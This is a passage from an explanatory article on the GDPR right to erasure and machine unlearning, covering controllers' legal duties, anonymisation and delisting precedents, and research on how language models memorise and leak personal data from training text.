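# Approximate machine unlearning and the legal right to erasure

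## The right to erasure and how models learn from personal data

The right to erasure, often called the right to be forgotten, lets a person require an organisation to delete the personal data it holds about them. In the European Union, this right is set out in Article 17 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. Machine unlearning techniques remove the influence of chosen records from a machine learning model after training. A developer can always do this by training a new model without the records, but that is very expensive for a large model. Much of the research therefore concerns approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing model until it resembles one that was never trained on the records. Lawyers and regulators have not settled whether this satisfies Article 17.

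In April 2024 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI because ChatGPT had given a wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI had refused the man's request to correct or erase the date, saying it had no way to correct it. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed in Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) that he was the man. The magazine accepted that OpenAI might be describing the limits of its technology correctly, since a trained model "can't just forget" its data. But Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, said that "the technology has to follow the legal requirements, not the other way around."

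If the date had been in a customer database, the request would have been routine. An engineer would have deleted the row and searched again to check that it was gone. A language model has no row to delete. In *Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 law review article, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad point out that the drafters of privacy laws had discrete databases in mind, whereas training mixes personal data into billions of parameters. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's data protection regulators act jointly, acknowledged in its July 2026 draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* that personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October.

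### Who may ask, and whom

The right to erasure belongs to the "data subject", the living person whom the data concerns. The European Union defines personal data as any information relating to someone who can be identified, directly by name or indirectly through details such as location data or an online identifier. Inaccurate information also counts, such as a wrong date of birth next to a real name. A person's citizenship doesn't matter. The GDPR covers organisations established in the Union, as well as those elsewhere, including American developers, that offer goods or services to people in the Union, even for free, or monitor their behaviour there.

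An erasure request goes to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The controller is not always easy to identify. Under the EDPB's draft, a developer that hires a firm to scrape the web to its written instructions is generally the controller, and the firm may be only a "processor" acting on its behalf. If a developer takes over a dataset that someone else scraped, the scraper is responsible for the scraping and the developer for its own use of the data. Two organisations that choose the collection criteria together are jointly responsible.

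The chain continues after training. In *Models in the dark*, Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) follow personal data from the dataset provider to the developer, the distributor, the company that hosts the model and finally the user. Distributors and hosts may train the model further on their own data. The resulting models are hard to trace because companies in the chain typically know little about anyone more than one step away. Someone who writes to the company behind a chatbot to request erasure may therefore reach a firm that never held the training data. Article 19 of the GDPR partly addresses this by requiring a controller that erases personal data to tell each recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

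If the controller refuses, the person can go to court or complain to a supervisory authority, the independent data protection regulator of a member state. For a company active in several EU countries, one authority takes the lead, normally that of the country where the company has its main establishment, which for many large technology companies is Ireland. According to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the group's public log of the Schrems complaint, the Austrian authority decided in September 2024 that it was not solely responsible for the case, and by January 2025 a complaint-handling unit at the Irish Data Protection Commission had the case. The complaint was still pending in December 2025.

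Ireland's Data Protection Commission also acts without waiting for complaints. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), dated 4 December, it reported that several companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages, and it reminded people of their right to opt out of AI training.

### Grounds, exceptions and deadlines

Wanting the data gone is not in itself a ground for erasure. Article 17(1) obliges the controller to erase personal data "without undue delay" where one of six grounds applies:

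- (a) the controller no longer needs the data for the purposes for which it collected or used them;
- (b) the person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal ground for the processing;
- (c) the person objects under Article 21, and the controller has no overriding legitimate grounds (against direct marketing, the objection alone is enough);
- (d) the controller processed the data unlawfully;
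- (e) EU or national law requires the erasure;
- (f) an online service collected the data from a child.

For scraped training data, ground (c) is probably the one that matters most. Developers seldom have consent, because they cannot ask everyone whose name appears on the web. As the EDPB notes, private developers usually rely on "legitimate interest" instead. This legal basis, in Article 6(1)(f), permits processing that is necessary for a legitimate interest, so long as the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Article 21 lets people object to processing on this basis for reasons relating to their own situation. The developer must then stop processing the person's data unless it demonstrates that it has compelling grounds that override the person's interests, or that it needs the data for legal claims. If it can demonstrate neither, it must erase the data.

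Ground (d), unlawful processing, is the other likely route to erasure. The EDPB gives the example of an organisation that gathers many public voice recordings to build a voice generator but takes no measures to protect the recordings or limit misuse. The organisation cannot rely on legitimate interest, so unless it has another legal basis, its processing is unlawful and the speakers can demand erasure without first objecting.

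Pending legislation would make the link between objection and erasure more important. The EU member states' governments announced their position on amending the GDPR in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), a press release of 21 October. They want a new article confirming that legitimate interest can support the development and operation of AI models, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German report on the text. They would keep the existing definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament is unlikely to settle its own position before February 2027.

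Article 17(3) lifts the duty to erase to the extent that the processing is necessary for one of five purposes: freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation or public task, public health, legal claims, and archiving, research or statistics. The research exception, which looks the most useful to a model developer, applies only in so far as erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Removing one person's records from a collection of billions will rarely do that.

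The list does not include cost, although the drafters considered it elsewhere in the same article. Under Article 17(2), a controller that has made data public must take reasonable steps to inform other controllers of the request, "taking account of available technology and the cost of implementation". Article 17(1) has no such wording for the controller's own copy. The GDPR also does not define "erase", which leaves room for argument about how much a developer must do.

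Article 12 requires the controller to tell the person what it has done within one month of receiving the request. The controller can take two more months if the number or complexity of requests makes that necessary, but it must explain the delay within the first month. If it refuses, it must say so within a month, give its reasons, and tell the person about the right to complain or sue. It must handle requests for free, although it may charge for or reject those it can show to be manifestly unfounded or excessive. If it has reasonable doubts about who is asking, it may request more information. Three months is ample time to delete a file, but it is a short time to retrain a large model, and new requests will arrive in the meantime.

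### What training does to a sentence

Suppose a web page in the training files contains the sentence "Anna Berger lives in Graz". Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here they might be "Anna", "Berger", "lives", "in", "Gr" and "az". The model takes the first four tokens and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Early in training it might give "Gr" a probability of 2 percent. The training program converts this into an error score, the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which here is about 3.9. A probability close to 100 percent would give a score close to zero.

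The program then works out, for each weight in the model, how the error would change if the weight were slightly larger. It shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

A large model has billions of weights, and one sentence can change many of them slightly. In practice, the program averages the slopes over a batch of examples before each update, so the update that includes Anna Berger's sentence also reflects unrelated text. The next batch changes the same weights again. By the end of training, each weight is the sum of its random starting value and a long series of small changes from all the training data, so no weight records Anna Berger's sentence alone.

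An engineer also can't look up her sentence's effect on the weights and subtract it. The program computed every later slope from weights that her sentence had already shifted, so without it, all the later nudges would have been slightly different too.

Her sentence may still be recoverable, since some models can reproduce passages of their training text word for word. But Grasshoff and colleagues stress that a model is not equivalent to its training data: it may retain nothing usable of a given record, and it may also produce information that no record contained. ChatGPT may well have invented the wrong date of birth it gave for Schrems. Finding out what a model holds about a person therefore requires testing the model itself.

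### Five places where the data may sit

A request to "delete my data" can concern five different things, and the technical difficulty varies a good deal between them.

| Place | What it may hold about Anna Berger | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training files | The web page with her sentence | Delete it |
| Logs | Her own chats, and other users' chats about her | Delete them |
| Retrieval database | Documents that the system looks up while answering | Delete them |
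| Weights | Traces of her sentence, spread over shared numbers | Retrain, or use approximate unlearning |
| Outputs | A new answer about her, true or false | Filter it, or remove its source |

Ordinary deletion works for files, logs and databases. Deleting a page from the training files keeps it out of the next model but does not change the current model's weights. Logs are easy to overlook, and because some companies reuse prompts and answers for further training, a forgotten log can carry the data into a later model. Many chatbots also fetch documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers, so a user who sees only the answer often cannot tell whether a fact came from a document or from the weights. If it came from a document, deleting that document solves the problem at once.

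Outputs are hard to erase because the system generates them anew each time, so deleting a stored answer does not stop the model from producing it again. In a second complaint, noyb objected that ChatGPT had falsely accused a user of murdering two of his children. The group asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and to fine-tune the model (train it a little further) so that it would stop producing such results.

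A developer can respond to an erasure request in three ways once a model has been trained. Retraining means deleting the person's records (the forget set) from the training files and training a new model from scratch. Approximate unlearning changes the existing weights so that the model resembles, but is not equivalent to, one trained without the forget set. An output filter blocks or alters prompts or answers and leaves the weights unchanged.

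Writers disagree about which of these count as "unlearning". Hutson and colleagues include the suppression of outputs. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, reserve the word for methods that change the model's parameters. A company that reports having "unlearned" somebody's data may therefore have left the parameters unchanged. Some companies do not promise even suppression. When OpenAI introduced a form for requesting the removal of personal data, it warned that a request "does not guarantee" removal from ChatGPT's outputs, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism*.

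### The first work on machine unlearning

Research on machine unlearning predates the GDPR. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang, two computer scientists at Columbia University, introduced the term "machine unlearning" at a security conference in 2015. A year earlier, the EU's highest court had recognised a right to be forgotten against search engines, and by October 2014 Google had removed 171,183 links under the ruling. In *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, Cao and Yang cited this as one reason for their work. Besides protecting privacy, they wanted to repair security software after an attacker had slipped false examples into its training data, and to rid recommendation systems of misleading entries. One member of their laboratory had found that deleting a record did not remove its influence. A friend had borrowed the member's laptop and searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!",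 and news about the show kept arriving on the owner's phone even after the owner deleted the search from the history.

They rewrote the learning algorithm so that the model depends on the training data only through a small number of sums. For example, suppose that 240 of the 1,000 spam messages used to train a simple spam filter contain the word "invoice". The filter stores the two totals and estimates the probability of the word in spam as 240/1,000, or 24 percent. To remove one message containing the word, the program subtracts one from each total and gets 239/999, about 23.9 percent. Retraining on the remaining 999 messages would give exactly the same figure.

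Cao and Yang judged such systems by completeness (how much of the data's influence disappears) and timeliness (how quickly it disappears), and tested four of them. Retraining Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, without a polluted sample took more than a day, while updating it with stored sums took less than a second. Each system required changes to between 20 and 300 lines of code.

The approach suits algorithms that reduce to sums of this kind, such as naive Bayes classifiers (including the spam filter) and k-means clustering. Training a neural network doesn't produce such totals. Each update depends on all the updates before it, so an engineer who wants the exact result has to return to the point where the record first entered training and rerun everything from there without it.

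## What the law counts as erasure

Cao and Yang measured forgetting against a model retrained without the data. The GDPR sets no such standard for erasure, so lawyers infer what a controller must achieve from the surrounding text, a few court rulings and regulators' decisions. Nearly all of these rulings and decisions concern ordinary files and databases.

Two provisions suggest that erasing data need not mean physically destroying it. Article 4(2) lists "erasure or destruction" among the operations that count as processing, which would be odd if the two words meant the same thing. Article 5(1)(e) forbids a controller to keep data "in a form which permits identification" for longer than necessary. A controller that removes everything that links a record to a person complies with that rule, even if it keeps the rest of the record.

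The EU's Court of Justice has used stricter language. In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant in Ireland sought access to his marked exam script, and the court remarked in passing that a candidate may later ask for the answers to be erased, "that is to say, destroyed". The remark did not decide the case, which was about access and fell under the directive that preceded the GDPR. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a survey of how organisations handle erasure requests, still cites it in a footnote to its discussion of anonymisation as a substitute for deletion.

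Hiding data does not count as erasure on either reading. The EDPB found that some controllers let people delete an account or an app but kept the data in their internal systems, believing they had complied. It said this confusion undermines the right to erasure.

### Anonymisation as erasure

In December 2018, Austria's data protection authority, the DSB, ruled on the case of a customer who had asked a company to erase everything it held about them. According to the *Austrian GDPR-tracker* by the law firm Wolf Theiss, the company destroyed its contract offers and the customer's email address and telephone number. It then manually overwrote the name and address with those of "Max Mustermann", a German placeholder name, and gave this dummy customer the same gender and date of birth. The customer objected that actual deletion should take priority.

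The DSB (2019) explained in its newsletter why it dismissed the complaint. A controller may choose the means of erasure, and removing the link between data and a person is acceptable in principle because the GDPR does not apply to data without such a link. But the DSB set the strict condition that neither the controller nor anyone else be able to restore the link without disproportionate effort. The company satisfied the authority with screenshots of its system and a clear description of the procedure. According to Wolf Theiss, it did not have to show that the erasure was completely irreversible.

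"Disproportionate effort" here means the work someone would need to do to recover the person's identity. The company's difficulty in deleting the record was not part of the test.

The DSB was arguably generous to the controller. A full date of birth and a gender can single out one person in a small customer base, and Wolf Theiss warns that log files may still lead back to the customer. In a passage of the decision translated by the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, the DSB accepted data as anonymous only if the controller had aggregated it so far that nobody could identify individual events. A dummy customer record with a real date of birth does not obviously meet that standard.

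datenrecht.ch also defends the principle. Data protection law ends where the link to a person ends, and a controller could lawfully collect the same anonymous data afresh the next day, so it would be contradictory to forbid the controller to produce it from data it already holds. This is persuasive if the anonymisation works. But the controller has a motive to stop early. Pohle and Hölzel (2020), in *Anonymisierung aus Sicht des Datenschutzes und des Datenschutzrechts*, point out that anonymising is itself an operation on personal data. They quote European regulators' own description of its aim, "retaining as much of the underlying information as required for the task". Someone who asks for erasure usually wants the opposite.

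The EDPB has not settled whether anonymisation counts as erasure. Its survey found that controllers commonly anonymise data instead of deleting it, often to keep it for statistics. Several authorities reported that some controllers had only masked part of a record or replaced names with codes, which does not meet the GDPR's requirements. This criticism is of poor anonymisation, and elsewhere the same document treats "deleted or fully anonymised" as equally good outcomes. In February 2026 the EDPB was still drafting guidelines on anonymisation.

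Under the Austrian approach, a dispute over a trained model would be about the result of the erasure rather than the method. A developer would not have to prove that it had destroyed anything, but it would have to prove, with more than screenshots, that nobody could recover Anna Berger's address from the weights without disproportionate effort.

### Cost and proportionality

The wording of Article 17(1) does not help a controller that finds both deletion and anonymisation too expensive, because it does not mention cost. Article 17(2), Article 25 on building data protection into the design of a system, and Article 32 on security all mention the cost of implementation, and Article 19 makes an exception for disproportionate effort (European Union, 2016). A court that compared these provisions would probably treat the omission from Article 17(1) as deliberate.

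Article 25 requires controllers to adopt measures that protect people's rights while "taking into account the state of the art" and the cost, so a developer might argue that it need only build the deletion tools it can afford. However, Article 25 also applies when the controller is choosing its means of processing, which for a model is before training. A developer that planned no way of honouring requests would therefore have a weak case for arguing later that honouring them is difficult.

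The better argument for a cost limit relies on recital 4 of the GDPR, which states that data protection is not an absolute right and must be balanced against other fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business, in accordance with proportionality. But recitals guide interpretation and cannot create an exception that the articles lack. Under Article 23, only the Union or a member state can restrict the right to erasure, not a company, and the restriction must be made through legislation that respects the essence of fundamental rights and is necessary and proportionate for one of the listed aims.

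Germany and Austria have such legislation. Section 35 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act lifts the duty to erase if the way the data is stored makes erasure impossible or disproportionately difficult, provided the person's interest in erasure is slight. The controller must restrict its use of the data instead. The exception does not cover unlawfully processed data, and it applies only to non-automated processing, such as paper files, so it will not help a developer. Section 4(2) of Austria's Data Protection Act does cover automated processing. If a controller can erase data only at certain times, for economic or technical reasons, it must restrict the processing until then. A developer with a fixed retraining schedule might cite this provision, but it only postpones erasure, and in the meantime the controller may do little with the data except store it. A developer whose chatbot keeps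 answering the public from the same weights would have trouble meeting that condition.

Article 12's exception for manifestly unfounded or excessive requests concerns abuse by the person asking, such as repeated requests. In its guidelines on the right of access, which Article 12 also governs, the EDPB says that a request is not excessive merely because it would take the controller a vast amount of work. Single requests from ten thousand different people are not repetitive, even if handling them all might ruin a developer.

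Article 11 looks more promising for the developer. Under it, controllers that do not need to know whom their data concerns do not have to collect extra information just to comply with the GDPR. If they can demonstrate that they cannot identify the person, the right to erasure does not apply. A developer could say that it cannot identify Anna Berger among billions of numbers. But the right applies again once she supplies information that allows the controller to identify her, and she can give her full name, her address and the web page with the sentence. The developer would still have difficulty finding and removing her data in the weights, but that is a different problem from not knowing who she is.

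Proportionality matters more once a case reaches a regulator. In *Land Hessen* (2024), the Court of Justice held that a supervisory authority that finds a breach need not impose a corrective measure if doing so is not appropriate, necessary or proportionate. An authority could therefore find that a developer has breached Article 17 and still decide that ordering a complete retraining goes too far, though the developer would not have fulfilled its duty. In *Újpest* (2024), the Court also held that an authority may order the erasure of unlawfully processed data even if nobody has asked for it.

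### Backups and data "beyond use"

The EDPB's survey shows how much imperfection regulators tolerate in practice. During 2025, 32 authorities examined how controllers handle erasure, nine of them through formal investigations and the rest by gathering facts. They contacted 7,943 organisations and received 764 replies. The EDPB identified seven recurring problems:

- missing or outdated internal procedures
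- inadequate staff training
- too little information for the people concerned
- misuse of the exceptions
- unclear retention periods
- personal data left in backups
- weak anonymisation

Almost two thirds of the participating authorities rated compliance as "average".

The sample is a poor guide to AI companies. More than half of the replies came from public bodies, and most respondents had received no erasure requests in the previous two years. Enforcement has been light. The Finnish authority fined a parking company €75,000, partly for keeping data it no longer needed, and the fine was later cut to €70,000. According to the law firm Matheson's summary, *EDPB Publishes CEF Report on the Right to Erasure*, Ireland's regulator had received more than 3,000 complaints about erasure since 2018 but had taken no enforcement action over the right when the survey was compiled.

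Removing one person's data from a backup can damage the whole backup, as it can with a trained model. Half of the authorities raised concerns about backups. Many controllers had no procedure for applying erasure requests to them and waited for a newer copy to overwrite the old one. The EDPB accepted that altering a backup is not always advisable, since an organisation may need an intact copy after a ransomware attack. If a controller leaves a backup unaltered for such a reason, it should keep a record of erasure requests and apply them, as far as possible, to any system it restores. It should also be able to demonstrate that it has erased the data. The Board did not say how long a backup may be kept, and it acknowledged that controllers need guidance on what "without undue delay" means for backups.

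The United Kingdom, which kept Article 17 in its own law after leaving the EU, has a name for this compromise. In a 2014 paper on deleting personal data, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) said that it would not insist on deletion if a controller had put the data "beyond use". The controller had to meet four conditions:

- it does not use the data, or try to use it, for any decision about the person or in any way that affects them
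- it gives no other organisation access to the data
- it protects the data with appropriate security
- it commits to deleting the data permanently if or when that becomes possible

The 2014 paper interpreted the Data Protection Act 1998, which Parliament has since replaced. The ICO kept the phrase "beyond use" in its guidance on the current law, but applied it more narrowly, to backups that a controller holds only until it overwrites them on an established schedule. The controller must tell people plainly what will happen to these copies. In 2025 the ICO put its guidance under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act. Citing "beyond use" today as a general alternative to deletion would be risky.

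Even the 2014 version would rarely cover a model in service. Such a model uses all or a large share of its weights to produce each answer, so it is hard to argue that any information they hold about Anna Berger is unused. An old version of the model, kept in a locked archive and scheduled for deletion, is much closer to a backup.

### Removal from search results

Search engines are the clearest case in which EU law accepts that information disappears from results while its source stays online. *Navigating EU Data Protection Law* (Bilsin, 2024) traces the modern right to be forgotten to *Google Spain*, which the Court of Justice decided in May 2014. Mario Costeja González had found that a search for his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about the auction of his property to recover social security debts. The Spanish authority took no action against the newspaper, because it had published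 the notices lawfully, but ordered Google to act. The court agreed that a search engine is responsible for its own processing. The search engine must remove links from the results for a person's name (delisting) if the information is, for example, no longer relevant, unless the public has a stronger interest in finding it.

The court decided two further cases on 24 September 2019. In one, *Google v CNIL*, the French data protection authority wanted Google to delist worldwide. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 112/19* (2019), EU law requires delisting on the versions of the search engine for all member states, together with measures that discourage users in the EU from reaching the links through other versions. Under the judgment, these measures must prevent such access or "at the very least, seriously discourage" it. The court thus accepted a barrier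 that a determined user might get round. The ruling covered the GDPR as well as the old directive, since the law-journal report *Google v. CNIL* (2020) includes Article 17(1) of the GDPR in its list of provisions.

The other judgment, *GC and Others*, concerned the conditions for delisting (Mondaq, *The Court of Justice of the European Union rules that there is*). Part of it dealt with outdated reports of criminal proceedings. The court held that even where the links may stay, the operator must rearrange the results so that the overall picture reflects the person's current legal position. An operator may therefore have to change what its system displays even when it doesn't have to delete anything.

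A developer that blocks answers about a person could cite all three rulings, although its position differs from Google's. A model's developer answers for both the weights and the outputs, whereas Google did not write the newspaper notices, and the newspaper had its own legal justification for keeping them online. The comparison still has force because a search engine also holds data in its own systems. After delisting, the page normally stays in Google's index and can still appear in response to other search terms. EU law therefore accepts that a controller may suppress a result and keep the underlying data.

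The law accepts delisting for a reason that may not apply to a model. A search for a person's name assembles a profile of them, and they can stop that processing. Indexing the page for other searches remains lawful because the public has an interest in finding it. Delisting therefore stops all the unjustified processing and leaves the rest. By the same reasoning, if Anna Berger objects only to a chatbot's answers about her, and the developer can justify its other uses of her data, blocking those answers might be enough. But if the developer had no legal basis for training on her data, or if her objection to its presence in the weights succeeds, blocking outputs leaves the disputed processing in place. The EDPB made a similar distinction in its 2020 guidelines on search engines. Delisting is the usual remedy, but in exceptional cases an operator must erase a page from its index altogether,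 for instance if the operator has ignored the publisher's instruction not to index the page.

The analogy also depends on an operator that controls the user's access to the data, as Google does for every search on its site. A developer that publishes a model's weights for download lacks this control, because anyone who runs a copy can leave out the filter.

### Deletion in California and South Korea

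California defines the required result more precisely than the EU but applies it to less data. Section 1798.105 of the state's Civil Code gives consumers a right to have a business delete personal information it has collected "from the consumer". This covers a person's chats with a chatbot but generally not a page about her that a developer scraped from someone else's website. The statute also excludes much publicly available information from its definition of personal information. One exception, which has no counterpart in Article 17, lets a business keep data for internal uses that match what the consumer would reasonably expect from it.

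The state's regulations settle two points that remain open in Europe. A business may comply by permanently erasing the information, de-identifying it or aggregating it, so anonymisation is expressly a form of deletion. It may also delay deleting information in archives and backups until it restores them to an active system or next uses them for a commercial purpose. A business that relies on de-identification must publicly commit not to re-identify the data and contractually bind recipients to the same rules. The GDPR has no equivalent requirement for anonymous data.

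South Korea sets a stricter standard than the Austrian authority, which did not require complete irreversibility. Under Article 36 of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, people who have obtained access to their data may ask for its erasure, unless another statute specifically requires the controller to collect the data. The controller must then take measures so that nobody can recover or restore it.

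South Korea also has a rule for systems from which data is hard to delete permanently. A 2022 amendment to the Act's enforcement decree covers the related duty to destroy data that a controller no longer needs. Controllers must normally delete electronic files permanently, so that they can't be recovered. If a system's technical characteristics make this markedly difficult, the controller must instead turn the data into anonymous information that nobody can restore.

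## How personal data remains in model weights

The Austrian and South Korean rules both depend on whether anyone could restore the data. An engineer can check a customer file directly, but to check a model, researchers have to prompt it or examine the probabilities it computes. The results depend a good deal on the kind of information they are looking for.

A model can produce information about Anna Berger in three ways. It may reproduce a text, such as "Anna Berger lives in Graz", word for word. It may have learned the fact without the wording, and answer "Graz" however a user phrases the question. Or it may infer something that no training record contained, such as that she speaks German, because people with names like hers usually do. These inferences can be accurate. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) cites an experiment in which large models inferred traits such as location,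 gender and income from people's Reddit posts with up to 85 percent accuracy. Unlearning cannot stop such inferences, because a model retrained without Anna Berger's records would make them too.

### Measuring extraction

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-2 generate hundreds of thousands of texts. They checked 1,800 of them and found that 604 contained memorised training data, in some cases including the names and contact details of real people. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 distinct training passages from ChatGPT for about $200. About 17 percent of the outputs they checked contained memorised personal information. Neither experiment measured how much more training data the models held.

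Researchers usually estimate how much training text a model has memorized by prompting it with the first 50 tokens of known 100-token training passages and checking whether it reproduces the remaining 50 exactly. The extraction rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

This test gives only a yes or a no for each passage, whereas chatbots normally choose among likely tokens at random and may answer differently each time. Probabilistic extraction therefore computes the chance that the model produces the whole continuation, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

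probability of the continuation = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If a model gives every token in a 50-token passage a probability of 90 percent, the chance of it generating the whole passage is about 0.5 percent, or once in 200 attempts. At 99 percent per token, the chance is about 60 percent. It is far lower for ordinary text, since there are usually many reasonable ways to continue a sentence.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. It counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 percent. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, only about 0.6 percent of random passages from Books3, a collection of pirated books in its training data, met that standard. But the results varied widely between books. Passages with a probability of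 at least 1 percent covered 91 percent of the first *Harry Potter* novel and less than 0.4 percent of the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, the model produced a nearly exact copy of the entire book. Safeguards in commercial products did not reliably prevent extraction. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) recovered text from all four commercial models it tested, from part of a chapter to almost a whole book.

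A low average extraction rate therefore provides very little information about any particular person. However, hardly any websites mention Anna Berger, compared with the thousands that quote *Harry Potter*.

### What raises memorisation

Each time a sentence appears in training, the weights change in a way that makes the model more likely to reproduce it. Later updates may erase the effect of one appearance, but probably not the effect of a hundred. *Hubble*'s developers built a family of models to study this, inserting synthetic biographies into the training data in controlled numbers of copies. *Hubble* (2025) reports that one test recovered email addresses from heavily duplicated biographies 86 percent of the time in an 8-billion-parameter model. The success rate fell when the tester started with less information about the person. Developers can reduce the risk by removing duplicates before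 training, but this won't remove a fact that many pages state in different words.

Repetition predicts memorisation less reliably in fine-tuning. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that models rarely memorised personal data in document headers, although headers were among the most frequent text in the data, and did so only when the training step size was about ten times larger. The headers were unrelated to the task the models were learning, which may explain why so little was memorised.

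Larger models memorise more. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) hand-checked 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the Pile, a public training dataset, and tested six models trained on it. When prompted with the text that preceded each item, the smallest model (160 million parameters) reproduced 2.7 percent of the items exactly, and the largest (6.9 billion) reproduced 13.6 percent. For email addresses alone, the rate rose from about 2 to nearly 20 percent.

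A model can complete a common phrase from its general knowledge of the language, but nothing in the language predicts distinctive text such as a stranger's phone number, so the model can lower its error on the number only by storing it. The number may still be hard to store. None of the six models reproduced more than 5 percent of the phone numbers, and the rate did not rise steadily with model size.

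Later fine-tuning can also bring back material that a model seemed to have lost. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 books from before their training cutoffs, and found that fine-tuning reactivated word-for-word recall of books from the original training. So a model that does not reproduce a text may still contain it. This is a problem for developers that let customers fine-tune their models, because developers can't test the versions customers will make.

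### How much a model can store

Some developers argue that a model is far too small to contain its training data. To test how much one can hold, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random sequences of tokens. Random data contains no patterns to learn, so any improvement in predicting it must come from memorisation. They measured this in bits:

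bits memorised = bits needed to write down the data without the model − bits needed with it

Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Specifying one token takes 11 bits, so a sequence takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If the trained model's predictions make it possible to encode the sequence in only 104 bits, the model has memorised the other 600. The researchers enlarged the dataset until the total number of memorised bits stopped rising, which happened at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

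Other experiments give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the estimate with an earlier one of about 2 bits, which came from synthetic facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits using random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2 bits per parameter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train when they fine-tune a model, though the true capacity may be higher. The figure depends on the kind of data and the length of training.

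Even by the highest estimate, an 8-billion-parameter model could store only about 29 billion bits. Meta trained a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves less than one five-hundredth of a bit per token. The model therefore cannot be a compressed copy of all its training data, which supports part of the developers' argument. But if a person's name and home town take 50 bits, 29 billion bits would have room for more than 500 million such facts, provided the model stored nothing else. So the capacity limit doesn't settle whether the model holds Anna Berger's address.

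### Why a correct answer may prove little

If a user types "Anna Berger, email:" and the model answers with her real address, it may have memorised the address or combined her first and last names with a common domain. If the chatbot searches the web, the address may also come from a page it has just retrieved.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, examined how often hints in the prompt explain such successes. They tested models on email addresses and phone numbers from public training data in 32 languages, using the preceding text as the prompt. The largest model reproduced about 1 percent of the email addresses and 0.2 percent of the phone numbers. The researchers then measured how much of each correct answer could be recovered from the prompt. For email addresses, the average share was 90 percent where the model succeeded and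 50 percent where it failed. Many of the reproduced phone numbers differed by only a digit or two from a fax number or extension in the prompt. When the researchers excluded prompts with strong hints, the success rate fell almost to zero in every language.

The result from Luo and colleagues weakens the finding of Subramani and colleagues, who did not screen out prompts that give the answer away, although the two teams also used different models and data. But Luo and colleagues go too far when they conclude that memorisation of personal data is rare. A correct completion of such a prompt cannot show whether the model had also stored the answer, and their test discards these cases. Email addresses built from a person's name are extremely common, so the test leaves out many addresses that the model may have memorised.

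A better approach is to compare training text with similar text that the model cannot have seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, a model with a public training set, and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. They asked the model to complete both:

| Length of the completion | Exact matches, training text | False-positive rate set by unseen text |
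|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

For the short completions, the false-positive rate was about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate. For the long completions, it was close to zero, and the only match counted as a false positive was text the model had probably seen.

They also propose a formal test for a single passage. It ranks the passage's probability among those of the unseen passages, which serve as controls:

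p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) ÷ (number of controls + 1)

If the passage scores higher than all 999 controls, the p-value is 1/1,000. A comparable passage that the model had never seen would score this high only about once in a thousand times. The result is reliable only to the extent that the controls resemble the passage.

Most of the personal data people want erased is short. The city name "Graz" is two tokens, and a date of birth is not much longer. Extraction gives its clearest evidence of memorization for passages of 50 tokens or more, so it works well for novels but is weakest for the facts in a typical erasure request.

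Information that appears in many places is hard to trace to one source. When Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested Phi-4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books, a few passages from one such book still passed their threshold. These were famous quotations, including ones from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, that were very likely in the training data from other sources. A public figure's date of birth may likewise appear on thousands of pages. If a model gives the date correctly, it has probably memorised it, but nobody can tell from which page, and removing one page from the training data would change little.

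### Facts about named people

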